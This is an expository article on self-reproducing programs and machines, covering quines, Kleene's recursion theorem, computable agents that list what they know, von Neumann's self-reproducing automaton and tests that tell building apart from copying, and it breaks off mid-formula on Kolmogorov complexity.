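# Self-reproduction by a computable agent, and whether it can know that its copy is identical and correct

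## Programs, agents that list what they know, and the question of the copy

In computability theory, the part of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do, a program reproduces itself when it outputs exactly its own code. Such programs exist in every ordinary programming language. The logic of knowledge studies what idealised reasoning agents can know, including about their own workings. Both subjects apply when the agent is a program that outputs an exact copy of itself. Even if the copying succeeds, the agent may not know that the output is its own code, or that what the copy goes on to assert will be true. Logicians have proved fairly precise results about when an agent can know these things.

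### Programs as text and as numbers

A program is a finite piece of text. A simple example is the program of a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine works on an endless tape divided into squares and is always in one of finitely many internal states. At each step it scans one square, and a finite table of rules determines what it prints there, which way it moves and which state it enters. This table is the program. Turing also devised a way to write any such table with a few letters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* reproduces. State number i becomes a D followed by i copies of A, symbol number j becomes a D followed by j copies of C, R and L stand for moves to the right and left, and a semicolon opens each rule. The rule "in state 1, on scanning symbol 0, print symbol 0, move right and go into state 2" is written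 ;DADDRDAA. Replacing the characters with digits (1 for A, 3 for D, 5 for R, 7 for the semicolon) turns this into 731335311. A complete program becomes one long whole number in the same way, and anyone can recover the text from the number.

The word *code* refers to both the finite text of a program and the number that stands for it, which logicians call an index. Every program has an index, so we can speak of "program number e". Programs with different indices can compute the same function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains, a programmer can pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it, so every computable function has infinitely many indices.

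A program encoded as a number can serve as input to another program. Turing's universal machine relies on this. Its tape starts with the code of another machine, which it simulates. At each step, it compares strings of letters to find the rule that applies, then writes the other machine's next configuration further along the tape. The rules and results are on the same tape, and the universal machine treats both as letters to compare, mark, copy and erase. A program can also use a code without running it, for example by measuring its length, pasting it into a longer program, or working out facts about what it would output.

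The programs useful for the logic of knowledge are those that produce lists. W_e is the set of all numbers that program number e outputs when it can run without a time limit. If the program never outputs anything, W_e is empty; if it lists the primes, W_e is the set of primes. Order and repetition make no difference. If 17 belongs to W_e, the program outputs it after a finite time, but if 17 does not belong, waiting may never reveal this, because a number that has not appeared yet might still appear. Logicians call a set that some program can list in this way *computably enumerable*. Sentences, like programs, are finite texts that can be numbered, so W_e can also be a set of sentences.

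### An agent as the list of what it knows

Philosophers have not settled what it means for a person to know something, let alone a machine. In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011), the logician Samuel Alexander avoids the question by imagining that a machine is asked to list everything it knows and is left undisturbed while it answers. He then identifies the machine with that list. He uses this imagined conversation to motivate the study of certain sets of sentences, and says the paper is not about artificial intelligence or conscious machines.

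The fullest version of the device concerns artificial intelligence. In *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Alexander supposes a deterministic machine that understands English, obeys commands, and is told to "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know." EA is Epistemic Arithmetic, the language of elementary arithmetic with one extra symbol for knowledge. The machine knows a sentence if and only if it would eventually list that sentence in its answer. An agent that kept observing the world would keep learning, so the definition uses the list the agent would produce if it received the command at a given moment and no input afterwards. Because the machine is deterministic and receives no further input, some program can produce the same list. A *computable agent* is an agent whose known sentences some program can list, and its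 *knowledge set* is the set of all those sentences, which is therefore W_e for some e.

Alexander argues that the definition is not circular, although the word "know" occurs in the command, because the machine's answer depends on how the machine understands the word, and no philosopher's definition can alter that. He compares it to defining "the 0 to the 0 of this calculator" as whatever the calculator displays when asked for 0 to the power 0. Some pocket calculators display 1 and others display an error, but nobody would find that definition circular. The argument requires the agent and the person applying the definition to be separate, and Alexander accepts the consequence that an agent could apply the definition to a child it had created, but not to its own knowledge.

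Epistemic Arithmetic has an extra symbol, K. For any sentence φ, K(φ) means "the agent knows φ" and is true exactly when φ is on the agent's list. Since K is part of the language, the list can contain sentences about the list itself. For example, an agent that lists K(1 + 1 = 2) knows that it knows that 1 + 1 = 2.

An agent's knowledge is *closed under deduction* if, whenever the agent lists both φ and "if φ then ψ", it also lists ψ. In symbols, this is K(φ → ψ) → (K(φ) → K(ψ)). An agent is *truthful* ("factive" in the logical literature) if everything it lists is true, that is, if K(φ) → φ holds for every φ. "Know" here means only "would list", so an agent that is not truthful can know falsehoods without contradiction.

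The agents in this literature normally know at least Peano arithmetic, the standard axiomatic theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, .... Alexander (2013) writes out the axioms in *A machine that knows its own code*. Zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Two axioms define addition (x + 0 = x, and x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y), and two more define multiplication in a similar way. The remaining axioms, of which there are infinitely many, are for induction. For each property that the language can express, there is an axiom that if zero has the property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. The theorems of Peano arithmetic are the sentences that follow from these axioms by logic.

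Alexander tries out the definitions on three very simple agents. One lists nothing, so it is truthful because its list contains nothing false. Another lists every sentence. Its knowledge is closed under deduction, but it is not truthful, because it lists 0 ≠ 0. It also lists every sentence of the form K(φ) → φ, which amounts to asserting its own truthfulness, so an agent's claim to be truthful is not evidence by itself that it is.

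The last of the three agents lists exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic. A program can do this by going through all finite texts, picking out the correct proofs, and printing the final line of each. This agent is truthful if the symbols refer to the ordinary whole numbers, but it does not know that it is truthful. The axioms of Peano arithmetic place no restriction on what K means, so they cannot rule out K(0 ≠ 0), and the sentence "if I know that 0 ≠ 0, then 0 ≠ 0" is not on the list. Most of the difficulty about copies arises because an agent can be truthful without knowing that it is.

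The definition asks the agent for an endless list of what it knows, instead of asking it to say yes or no to whether it knows a given sentence. Alexander shows that the yes-or-no test would make every agent a bad reasoner. The proof uses the halting problem: no program can tell in general whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose an agent says yes to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and never to a falsehood, and is asked whether it knows that some program stops. If the program does stop, Peano arithmetic proves this, so the agent says yes. If the program runs for ever, a yes would endorse a falsehood, so the agent says no. Its answers would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. An agent that never says yes to a falsehood must therefore fail to say yes to some theorem. Take such a theorem with the shortest possible proof. Either it is an axiom, or it follows in a single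 step from two sentences the agent claims to know, and the agent has failed to draw the conclusion. A list avoids this problem because a sentence's absence so far never counts as a "no".

All of this is heavily idealised. The agent has unlimited time and memory, makes no mistakes, never tires, and in most of the theorems knows infinitely many axioms and everything that follows from them. No real machine meets these assumptions, which are made so that proofs are possible. Alexander compares them to the frictionless plane in physics. The theory does not cover less ideal agents, but *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) describes what might happen if somebody tried the experiment on one, isolating it by cutting off its senses. It might assert 1 = 0 out of spite, fall silent, or demand its senses back. It might list two premises and never list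 the conclusion. A well-behaved agent might also trust a badly behaved one and pick up its errors.

Identifying an agent with its list is a drastic idealisation. An agent in this sense does not act or observe anything. If two programs list the same sentences, they count as the same agent, even if one is a thousand times faster and they share almost no code. In another paper, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), Alexander concedes the computer scientist Pei Wang's point that a generally intelligent machine is much more than a set of mathematical facts. The negative results are least affected by the idealisation, because if even an agent with endless time and perfect logic cannot know something about itself while remaining truthful, extra speed or memory will not help.

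### The puzzle

The same paper contains a theorem about agents that create other agents. If a truthful parent creates a truthful child, and knows both the child's code and that the child is truthful, then the parent exceeds the child on a certain measure of mathematical knowledge. The measure's values are ordinals, numbers that mark positions in a well-ordered sequence and can continue past all the finite ones. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can work with its own code, so a parent can print its own code and make the printout its child. Parent and child then run the same code, list the same sentences and have the same ordinal. Since the parent wrote out the child's code, it seems to know it. If it also knows that the child is truthful, the theorem implies that the parent's ordinal is greater than itself, which is impossible. Either the theorem is wrong or some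 part of this scenario cannot happen.

The story combines three questions that need separate answers. One is whether the agent can make the copy at all. The test is to compare the program's text with its output, character by character, and an agent that knows nothing could pass it.

An agent can print a copy of its own program without knowing that it is a copy. Suppose the printed text is program number e. For the agent to know that e is a copy of itself, its list must include the sentences that connect the two, which have the form "I know φ if and only if program e lists φ". Printing e does not put these sentences on the list, just as a person can copy out a page in a language they cannot read without knowing that it describes them.

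The remaining question is whether the agent can know that the copy is *correct*, meaning that everything program e lists is true. An agent that recognised e as its own code and knew the copy to be correct would also know that it is itself truthful. Alexander answers the objection about printed copies using the logician William Reinhardt's result that a suitably idealised truthful agent cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Such an agent, if it knows the printout to be itself, therefore cannot also know that the printout is truthful.

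## How a program can output its own code

A program cannot output its own code just by printing a quoted copy of the whole program. If the program has n characters, the quoted copy also has n characters, and the print command and quotation marks bring the total above n. For example, the Python program `print('hello')` outputs the word hello. Outputting that program requires `print("print('hello')")`, outputting this second program requires a third, longer one, and so on without end.

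The same regress comes up in computer security. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) considers servers that must check that they are all running the right programs before they exchange confidential data. Each server compares the hash of the other's program, a short digest that changes when the program's text changes, with a value stored in its own code. But writing the hash of program A into program B changes B's hash, so the value stored in A is out of date. Correcting A changes A's hash, so B must be corrected in turn, and so on forever.

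### One stored text, used twice

A *quine* is a program that takes no input and outputs exactly its own code. Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in 1979 in honour of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied indirect self-reference. By convention a quine may not open its own file and copy it, since that counts as input. (In some languages an empty file is a valid program that outputs nothing, which technically satisfies the definition.)

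A quine avoids the regress by storing a text with a gap in it, and then filling the gap with that same text. The trick works in English too:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Somebody who follows this instruction produces an exact copy of it. They write the words inside the quotation marks twice, once as plain text and once as a quotation.

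Here is a quine in Python:

```
c='c=%r;print(c%%c)';print(c%c)
```

The line consists of two instructions with a semicolon between them. The first stores the 16 characters inside the quotation marks under the name `c`. The second prints `c%c`. When a percent sign stands between a string and a value, Python treats the string on the left as a template and the value on the right as the filling for its gaps. Here both are `c`. Python goes through the template once, from left to right:

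1. It copies the first two characters, `c=`.
2. At `%r`, which marks the gap, it inserts the filling as a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it: `'c=%r;print(c%%c)'`.
3. It copies `;print(c`.
4. At `%%` it writes a single percent sign. A lone percent sign in a template would mark another gap, so the template needs two to produce one.
5. It copies `c)`.

Put together, these pieces are `c='c=%r;print(c%%c)';print(c%c)`, which is the program, all 31 characters of it. Python does not go through the inserted text a second time, so the `%r` and the `%%` inside the quotation marks stay as they are. (The print command also adds a line break, so for an exact match the program's file has to end with one.)

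The stored text is about half the length of the program. It has a two-character gap where the program has an 18-character quotation, and the program fills the gap by quoting the stored text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, similarly describe a quine as a template plus an instruction that fills the template with itself. They match these parts to those of the self-building machine that John von Neumann designed in the 1940s.

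In *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability*, Karper (2013) gives a recipe that does not need Python's `%r`. The programmer writes a function that prints its argument plain, then an opening bracket, the argument in quotation marks, and a closing bracket. The programmer then applies the function to its own source. The recipe also works in C, Java and Haskell.

### Building an argument into a program

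Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that quines exist in every general-purpose programming language, whatever its quoting rules, and that a program can do much more with its own code than print it.

Write φ_e for the function that program number e computes, so that φ_e(y) is its output on input y. (This φ has nothing to do with the φ that stands for a sentence in K(φ).) A program may run for ever on some inputs, and then φ_e(y) has no value. An equation between two such expressions means that both have the same value or that neither has one. The theorem is then:

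> **Recursion theorem.** For every computable function g(x, y) there is a program e such that φ_e(y) = g(e, y) for every y.

We can think of g as a task with two inputs, a code x and some data y. Any program for g must be given both. By the theorem, there is also a program that needs only y and performs the task with its own code as x.

The proof uses one tool, the *s-m-n theorem*, which is also due to Kleene. It says that there is a mechanical way to build an argument into a program. Take a program that reads two numbers and multiplies them:

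```
read x; read y; output x*y
```

To fix the first number at 3, replace the instruction that reads it with one that sets it:

```
x := 3; read y; output x*y
```

The new program reads one number and triples it. Let s(p, a) be the code that results from building the value a into program p in this way. Then

φ_{s(p, a)}(y) = φ_p(a, y).

The function s is computable, and it always gives an answer, even if p would never stop, because it only edits text and does not run p. The name comes from Kleene's notation, in which s has two indices, m for the number of inputs to build in and n for the number left open. In *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Jones points out that programmers know s as a program specialiser or partial evaluator.

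Textbooks often prove the s-m-n theorem by coding programs as products of prime powers and doing arithmetic on them. Caporaso and Corriero (2007), in *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash*, complain that this hides a simple computation under numerical technicalities. They prove the theorem's main consequences with ordinary C programs and again with shell scripts.

### The proof

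A natural first attempt is to take a program p for the function g and build p into itself. The result is s(p, p), and

φ_{s(p, p)}(y) = φ_p(p, y) = g(p, y).

This almost works, but the program that runs is s(p, p), while the code it works with is p, the text before anything was built in. Karper derives the theorem by starting from this attempt and correcting the mismatch by having the program perform the task on s(x, x) instead of x.

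So consider the function g(s(x, x), y), with inputs x and y. It is computable, because g and s are, and therefore some program computes it. Call that program v:

φ_v(x, y) = g(s(x, x), y).

Now build v into itself, and let e = s(v, v). For every y,

φ_e(y) = φ_{s(v, v)}(y) = φ_v(v, y) = g(s(v, v), y) = g(e, y).

The first and last steps use the definition of e, the second uses the s-m-n theorem, and the third uses the definition of v with v as its first input.

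It is easier to believe with the programs written out. The program v is

```
read x; read y; z := s(x, x); output g(z, y)
```

and e is the same thing with v built in:

```
x := 'v'; read y; z := s(x, x); output g(z, y)
```

Here 'v' stands for the complete text of v in quotation marks. When e runs, the third instruction replaces `read x` in v with a quotation of v. The result is the code of e, so from then on z holds the whole text of the program that contains it. The Python quine works the same way, with `%r` in the role of `read x` and `c%c` in the role of s(x, x).

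The proof uses only two facts about the programming language: every computable function has a program, and s exists. It does not use a universal program, the counterpart of Turing's universal machine, although many applications of the theorem need one. For a given g, infinitely many programs would work.

### What a program can do with its own code

To get a quine, let g(x, y) = x, which returns the code x and ignores the data y. The theorem then gives a program e with φ_e(y) = e for every y, so e outputs its own code whatever the input. The same argument works for programs that take no input.

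Replacing "return x" with some other task gives other self-referential programs. If g(x, y) is the number of characters in program x, then e outputs its own length. A version of the Python quine does this:

```
c='c=%r;print(len(c%%c))';print(len(c%c))
```

The program has 41 characters and prints 41. The much shorter `print(8)` also prints its own length, but only because the number happens to match its eight characters. The recursion theorem guarantees a program that prints any chosen computable property of its own text, including properties that nobody could match by trial and error.

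The hash of a text is such a property, so the theorem solves Imamura's problem with the servers. Each program reconstructs the other's complete source while running and computes the hash from that, so neither has to store the other's hash. With two programs, the solution needs a version of the theorem that covers several programs at once, which Imamura credits to the logician Raymond Smullyan: for any computable g and h there are programs a and b with φ_a(y) = g(a, b, y) and φ_b(y) = h(a, b, y). Imamura's software puts the templates for all the programs into one block of data, copies the block into each program, and adds a function that can rebuild any program's source from it.

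A program can also run its own code instead of measuring it. For a fixed number T, let g(x, y) simulate program x on input y for T steps, then output the result if x has stopped and "unfinished" otherwise. The theorem gives a program e that simulates the first T steps of its own run. Zhang and colleagues take this program from a textbook by Nigel Cutland, who named it "introspection". They build a model of self-improvement around it, in which a program simulates itself, scores the run and outputs a modified version of its code. They add that the construction does not show that any existing language model works this way.

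The program e never simulates its own run to the end. It has to reconstruct its code before it can simulate anything, and an ordinary simulator takes at least one real step for each simulated step. If e stopped after t steps, with t no greater than T, it would have needed more than t steps to simulate them, which is a contradiction. So e always outputs "unfinished".

Without the limit of T steps, g(x, y) is just φ_x(y), and the theorem is useless because it provides a program with φ_e(y) = φ_e(y), which is true of every program. Jones looked at this case and found that the program constructed in the proof runs for ever, reconstructing itself and then simulating a program that does the same. Zhang and colleagues justify the limit on the grounds that the theorem applies only to functions that always give an answer. That is true of the version they use, but Kleene's version also covers functions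 that sometimes give none, so it still applies without the limit.

The recursion theorem is named for another of its uses, which is defining functions recursively. Let g(x, 0) = 1, and for larger n let g(x, n) = n · φ_x(n − 1). The theorem then gives a program e with φ_e(0) = 1 and φ_e(n) = n · φ_e(n − 1), so e computes the factorial n! = 1 · 2 · … · n. Programmers would normally write this as a function that calls itself. Turing machines have no instruction for such a call, but by the recursion theorem they can still compute any function defined this way.

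### Same behaviour without the same text

Many authors state a different result under Kleene's name. It is due to Hartley Rogers, who published it in a textbook in 1967:

> **Rogers's fixed-point theorem.** For every computable function f that always gives an answer, there is a program e such that φ_e = φ_{f(e)}.

Here f transforms programs into programs. It might, for example, swap two instructions or delete every third line. Whatever f does, some program e computes the same function as its transformed version, f(e).

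The programs e and f(e) behave identically, but their code can differ. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives the example f(n) = n + 1, which changes the code of every program by replacing it with the program that has the next number. There must still be two programs with consecutive numbers, e and e + 1, that behave identically on every input. According to *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017), Rogers's theorem means that every computable change to a program's syntax has a *semantic* fixed point, and Kleene's theorem means that we can always write a program in terms of its own source.

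Each theorem follows quickly from the other. To get Rogers's from Kleene's, let g(x, y) = φ_{f(x)}(y), which a universal program can compute. Kleene's theorem then gives an e with φ_e(y) = φ_{f(e)}(y). To get Kleene's from Rogers's, let p be a program for a given computable function g, and let f(x) = s(p, x). Then φ_{f(x)}(y) = g(x, y), so a fixed point e of f satisfies φ_e(y) = φ_{f(e)}(y) = g(e, y).

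However, a 2009 thesis by Samuel Moelius, cited in the same work on intensional recursion, compared the formulations in detail and concluded that Kleene's is more natural and general. One reason is that Kleene's proof also works for restricted languages that have no universal program.

Whether a program is a quine depends on its text as well as its behaviour, as an example from Rogers's theorem shows. Let f(x) be the program "print x". The theorem gives a program e that behaves like f(e), which is "print e", so e outputs its own code and is a quine. The program f(e) does exactly the same thing, but its text differs from e, so it is not a quine.

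Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, uses this gap between text and behaviour to prove that some Turing machine, started on a blank tape, outputs itself. A Turing machine may leave scratch work on the tape after its answer, which would spoil the copy. However, there is a computable function t that turns any machine into one that computes the same function and then erases everything except the answer. Applying the recursion theorem to t gives a machine e whose answer is t(e), possibly followed by scratch work. The machine t(e) computes the same function as e, so its answer is also t(e), and it leaves nothing else on the tape. Therefore t(e) reproduces itself, although e need not.

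### From two lines in 1938 to working programs

Kleene found the result before July 1935, while working on the lambda-calculus, a notation for functions that his teacher Alonzo Church had devised. He called the result "circular definition". In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981), Kleene recalls that he needed it again for a paper published in 1938, remembered that he had it in the lambda-calculus, and found a new proof less than one line long. He also noted that it was useful to him because the task g may depend on the program itself, not just on the function it computes.

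That 1938 paper is about notations for ordinals. Moschovakis writes that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in the last two lines of a section, then used it on the next page to show that the ordinals with constructive notations form an initial segment of the countable ones. The shortness of the proof has puzzled readers ever since. When some of his students asked how he had found it, Kleene replied that he just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem, though Moschovakis suspects that the lambda-calculus guided him. Kleene used the theorem in 1951 to study von Neumann's self-reproducing automata, and gave it its present name in a textbook the following year. It is often called the *second* recursion theorem because the same book contains another one. Moschovakis discusses eighteen results across logic that depend on it.

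None of this work addressed how large or slow the programs would be. Jones and three colleagues implemented the construction in 1989, and Jones returned to it in 2013 with a different language and further experiments. Coding programs as prime powers was quite impractical, so he represented them as trees, as Lisp does. With this representation, a tiny language with no loops or tests is enough for the construction. Every program in that language runs in constant time, because the computer can pass a pointer to a stored text instead of copying the text character by character.

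The programs are bulky, however. The program e contains the instructions for g and for the specialiser s, and a quotation of v, which contains both sets again. The computer can keep one shared copy of the repeated instructions in memory, but a printout includes every repetition.

Self-reproduction also takes longer in a language that handles programs as strings of symbols. Jones tested one that Lawrence Moss had designed for proving the theorem. Even for a small task, the program took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to reconstruct its own code before it read its input. Moss's version of the construction did this about twice as fast as Kleene's. The program reconstructs its code even when it has no use for it. If g(x, y) = y, then e only has to return its input, but it still builds a complete copy of itself first. In that case, a simple optimiser that deletes instructions with no effect on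 the output eliminated the unnecessary copying.

To find φ_e(n − 1), the factorial program runs a simulator on its own code. The simulated program then runs a simulator on *its* code, and so on, until there are n simulators inside one another. The 1989 group had expected the running time to grow in proportion to n, but it grew exponentially with n. They solved this by adding a symbol to the language whose value is always the text of the program currently running, and an instruction for running a given text. The factorial program then took linear time. However, every program in the language now had to run through an interpreter, and Jones later called the change "somewhat inelegant (even hacky)".

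Imamura's 2026 figures suggest that program size and running time no longer matter much for simple tasks. A 0.9-kilobyte template for two programs that refer to each other produced programs of 3.4 kilobytes each. Each program reconstructed and hashed the other's source in less than a tenth of a second. A server that also had to rebuild the other's compiled system image took about seven seconds. These programs only hash texts or rebuild images, so they avoid the nested simulation that slowed down the factorial.

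### Having the text and knowing whose it is

The recursion theorem gives a program access to its own code: at some point in the run, a variable holds e. People often describe this by saying that the program knows its own code. Zhang and colleagues do so too, although they put "knows" in quotation marks. If knowledge is what an agent would list, the description is wrong, and a small change to the Python quine shows why:

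```
c='d=%r;print(d%%d)';print(c%c)
```

This program outputs `d='d=%r;print(d%%d)';print(d%d)`, which is a quine but not the program that produced it. The original quine and the altered program both store a text, fill it with itself, and print the result. Only the original outputs its own code, but nothing either program does depends on whether its output matches its code. Finding out whether they match requires a comparison with something outside the reconstruction, such as the hash that the hardware platform reports when one of Imamura's servers checks its own source.

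A program can also use its own code in a false statement about itself. Let g(x, y) be the sentence "program number x never outputs anything". The theorem gives a program e that outputs "program number e never outputs anything". This sentence contains the program's correct number, but it is false because the program outputs it.

The recursion theorem helps write the sentences that identify program e as the agent itself, because it lets the program that produces the agent's list use the number e. But somebody still has to put them on the list, as Alexander did when he constructed his machine that knows its own code.

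## Machines that build copies of themselves, and machines that are merely copied

A quine only outputs text, which does nothing until something runs it. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a second working machine like itself from loose parts. He outlined a design in lectures in 1949, and worked on a more rigorous version in 1952 and 1953 but never finished it. Arthur Burks completed that version and published it with the lectures in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

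### The design

In the 1949 version, the machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts of about a dozen kinds, including girders, muscles that contract when stimulated, and organs that weld parts together or cut them apart. Every machine X made of such parts has a description, d(X), in binary digits. The description is a physical chain of girders in which a joint with a side piece stands for 1 and a joint without one stands for 0.

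The machine has three units. The constructor A takes a description d(X) and builds X, using up the description as it goes. The copier B takes any description, uses it up and makes two new copies. The controller C switches A and B on in the right order, ties things together and cuts them loose. To start, somebody attaches the description d(A + B + C) to the machine A + B + C. One cycle then goes as follows:

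1. C starts B, which turns the description into two copies. There is now one machine with two descriptions.
2. C starts A, which follows one of the descriptions and builds a second A + B + C. There are now two machines and one description.
3. C ties the remaining description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The new machine can now go through the same cycle, but the old one has no description left to work from. Burks points out that the old machine could keep a description if B made three copies instead of two. The later version of the design is set on an infinite grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. In that version, the machine builds first and copies the description afterwards, and reading the description does not destroy it.

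In both versions the machine uses the description twice. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. If the machine could only follow descriptions, its description would also have to describe itself, which leads to the same regress as quoting a whole program inside itself. On the grid, the description is too large to fit inside the machine it describes. A machine that fills a rectangle of n cells needs a description of at least 2n + 12 cells, because the description has a number for every cell and commas between the numbers. Von Neumann solved this by letting d(A + B + C) describe only the three units and having B supply the description by copying it. He also explained why the design is not circular. The definitions of A and B do not mention any particular X, and C works for every X, so the machine to be built can be A + B + C itself.

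The Python quine `c='c=%r;print(c%%c)';print(c%c)` has corresponding parts. The stored text `c` is the description, and `c%c` uses it twice, first as a template, which does the constructor's job, and then as the text inserted into that template, which does the copier's. The match between the two constructions is looser than the isomorphism Zhang and colleagues describe, because Python does both jobs in a single pass and builds only text.

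Von Neumann also considered a machine that would inspect another machine and copy it directly, without a description. The copier would have to send a signal into each cell and observe the response to find out the cell's state. In a working machine, these signals could activate other parts and change the original during the inspection. A description is passive, so the copier can examine it without this risk. He thought direct copying would very likely fail even without this problem, because it would lead to a logical paradox, but he did not prove this.

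### What should count as self-reproduction

Neither A nor B reproduces itself alone. If A receives d(A), it builds another A, but the new A has no description and can build nothing until somebody supplies one. B will duplicate any description, including d(B), but it never makes another B, and the descriptions play no active part in the copying.

The general difference between the complete machine and things that merely multiply is harder to state. Von Neumann's example was a growing crystal, which reproduces itself by any naive definition, although nobody would call it a self-reproducing machine. A simpler case is a grid in which every cell is 0 or 1, and a 0 turns into a 1 if any of its eight neighbours is a 1. A single 1 grows into a 3 by 3 block of 1s, then a 5 by 5 block, so each 1 has in a sense copied itself into the neighbouring cells.

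Requiring the object to be complicated would exclude this case, but not patterns copied under a rule usually credited to the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours (above, below, left and right) are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Over two steps, a cell can influence a diagonal neighbour by two routes, for example right then up or up then right, and the two influences cancel. Its influences on itself also cancel, so it affects only the cells exactly two places away in a straight line. Two steps of the rule therefore work like one step with neighbours two cells away, four steps like one with neighbours four cells away, and so on. After 8 steps, a pattern five cells wide becomes four exact copies, each 8 cells from where the original was, with nothing in between. After 72 steps there are sixteen copies. This happens to every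 pattern, however intricate, because the rule does the copying regardless of what the pattern contains.

A computer file is a more familiar case. Zhang and colleagues observe that copying a file is easy but depends on the operating system's copy command, which is not part of the file. In this respect, the file is like a description that B duplicates.

### Telling the cases apart by changing something

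Von Neumann suggested that a self-reproducing machine should also be able to pass on mutations. A random change to A, B or C usually stops reproduction, while a change to the description appears in the next generation. Suppose the machine also carries a unit D that plays no part in reproduction. If a change to the description turns D into another unit, later generations will inherit the new unit.

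Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, turns this idea into a definition. A cellular automaton is a grid in which a fixed rule works out each cell's next state from the states of the cells around it. An object in such a grid is a self-reproducer if it meets four conditions:

- It multiplies without limit. For every number N, there is a time when N separate descendants exist, each surrounded by blank cells. A descendant need not look like the parent, but a short program must be able to compute either from the other.
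- It divides into two parts that respond differently to changes. If we replace the contents of the first part, then for at least half of all possible replacements, the descendant reveals what we put there. If we replace the contents of the second part, then for at least half of the replacements, the descendant carries almost no trace of them.
- A short program can work out the second part from the first.
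- If we remove the second part, the first no longer multiplies.

Doubrovinski calls the first part the object's code and the second its machine. (This is a narrower sense of "code" than the whole text of a program. In a quine, it would cover only the stored text.) The Python quine shows how the test works. Outside quotation marks, Python ignores a # and anything after it on the line, so we can add one without affecting what the program does. Add it first to the stored text:

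```
c='c=%r;print(c%%c)#';print(c%c)
```

The output has a # in its stored text and another at the end of the line, and it reproduces itself exactly from then on. The change is inherited. Now leave the stored text alone and add the # to the instructions:

```
c='c=%r;print(c%%c)';print(c%c)#
```

The output is the original quine, with no #. The program rebuilds its instructions from the stored text, so a change to the instructions disappears after one generation.

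If somebody uses the operating system to copy this last program instead of running it, the copy keeps the #. But running the unaltered quine and copying its file give identical results, so the result doesn't show which happened. Doubrovinski proves a general version of this in a simplified model, where an object is a pair consisting of a tape and a machine, both strings of 0s and 1s. Under each of two laws, a child gets a copy of the parent's tape. The first law rebuilds the child's machine from the first few digits of that tape, and the second copies the parent's machine. If the first tape is 1011 and the first machine is 10, every descendant is the same pair under both laws. An exact match between parent and child is therefore no evidence of how the child was made, and no calculation on the complete record of the run can distinguish building from copying. If the first machine is 11 instead,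 its children have the machine 10 under the first law and 11 under the second.

Doubrovinski proves that the definition excludes two of the hard cases. The infecting cells fail the first condition because they form blocks that grow and merge but never split into separate objects. Fredkin's rule fails the last condition because, whichever part of a pattern we remove, it still copies the rest.

The definition is only conjectured to include von Neumann's machine. A proof would have to specify every cell of the machine and show that its descendants never collide, which no simulation can establish for all generations. The second condition may be a worse problem. Von Neumann's description on the grid uses only two of the 29 states, one for 0 and one for 1. The condition covers replacements drawn from all 29, and a copier that can distinguish only two states cannot pass on the rest. Doubrovinski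 expects a counting argument to settle the matter, but the condition seems too strict and should probably cover only replacements written in those two states.

Even a genuine self-reproducer gets some help from its surroundings. Von Neumann's machine needs a supply of parts, and the quine needs Python to fill in its template. Doubrovinski therefore also tries to measure how much of the reproduction the object itself carries out. One possible measure is the length of the shortest description of any machinery that could replace the object's own and still make the original object multiply. But a description can be an instruction to search, such as "try every arrangement until one reproduces", so even very intricate machinery might count as simple.

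Doubrovinski prefers to measure the length of the shortest proof, in a fixed theory such as Peano arithmetic, that some such machinery exists. A search can show that a candidate has made a thousand copies, but no finite run can show that it will keep multiplying, so the proof has to contain a reason why it will. If the rule copies any description that lies next to a special cell, and puts a new special cell next to each copy, a short proof by induction is enough. For von Neumann's machine, the proof would presumably have to show that the constructor and the copier work correctly, which should make it much longer. In principle, a program can check whether a proof of a given length exists by going through all texts up to that length. However, a stronger theory may have far shorter proofs, so the measured length is meaningful only relative to the chosen theory.

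### Whether a child can be more complex than its parent

Von Neumann began with an apparent contradiction between machines and living things. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another must apparently contain a full description of it, plus rules for building. This suggests that complexity always falls from parent to child. But living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more complicated through evolution.

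Von Neumann concluded that a machine below a certain critical size can make only simpler machines, while one above it can make machines as complex as itself or more so. He called this complexity "complication", by which he meant roughly "the potentiality to do things", and he admitted that the idea was vague. He thought the claim would hold even if complexity were measured by counting parts, and guessed that the critical size was in the millions for parts like his.

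His design does show that the number of parts can increase. With the description d(A + B + C + D) attached, the machine A + B + C, which has no unit D, builds A + B + C + D and gives it a copy of the description. The child then has everything the parent started with, plus a working D. Von Neumann never proved that a threshold exists, and he recognised that any threshold would depend on the choice of parts. Python, for example, supplies such powerful parts that 31 characters are enough for a quine.

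Algorithmic information theory, which dates from the 1960s, measures the complexity of a text x by its *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that takes no input, outputs x and then stops. A long text can have low complexity. The handbook chapter *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) gives the example of n ones in a row, which a program of about log n bits can output. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter added.

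Now suppose a parent program p takes no input, outputs the code of one child q, and stops. Then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

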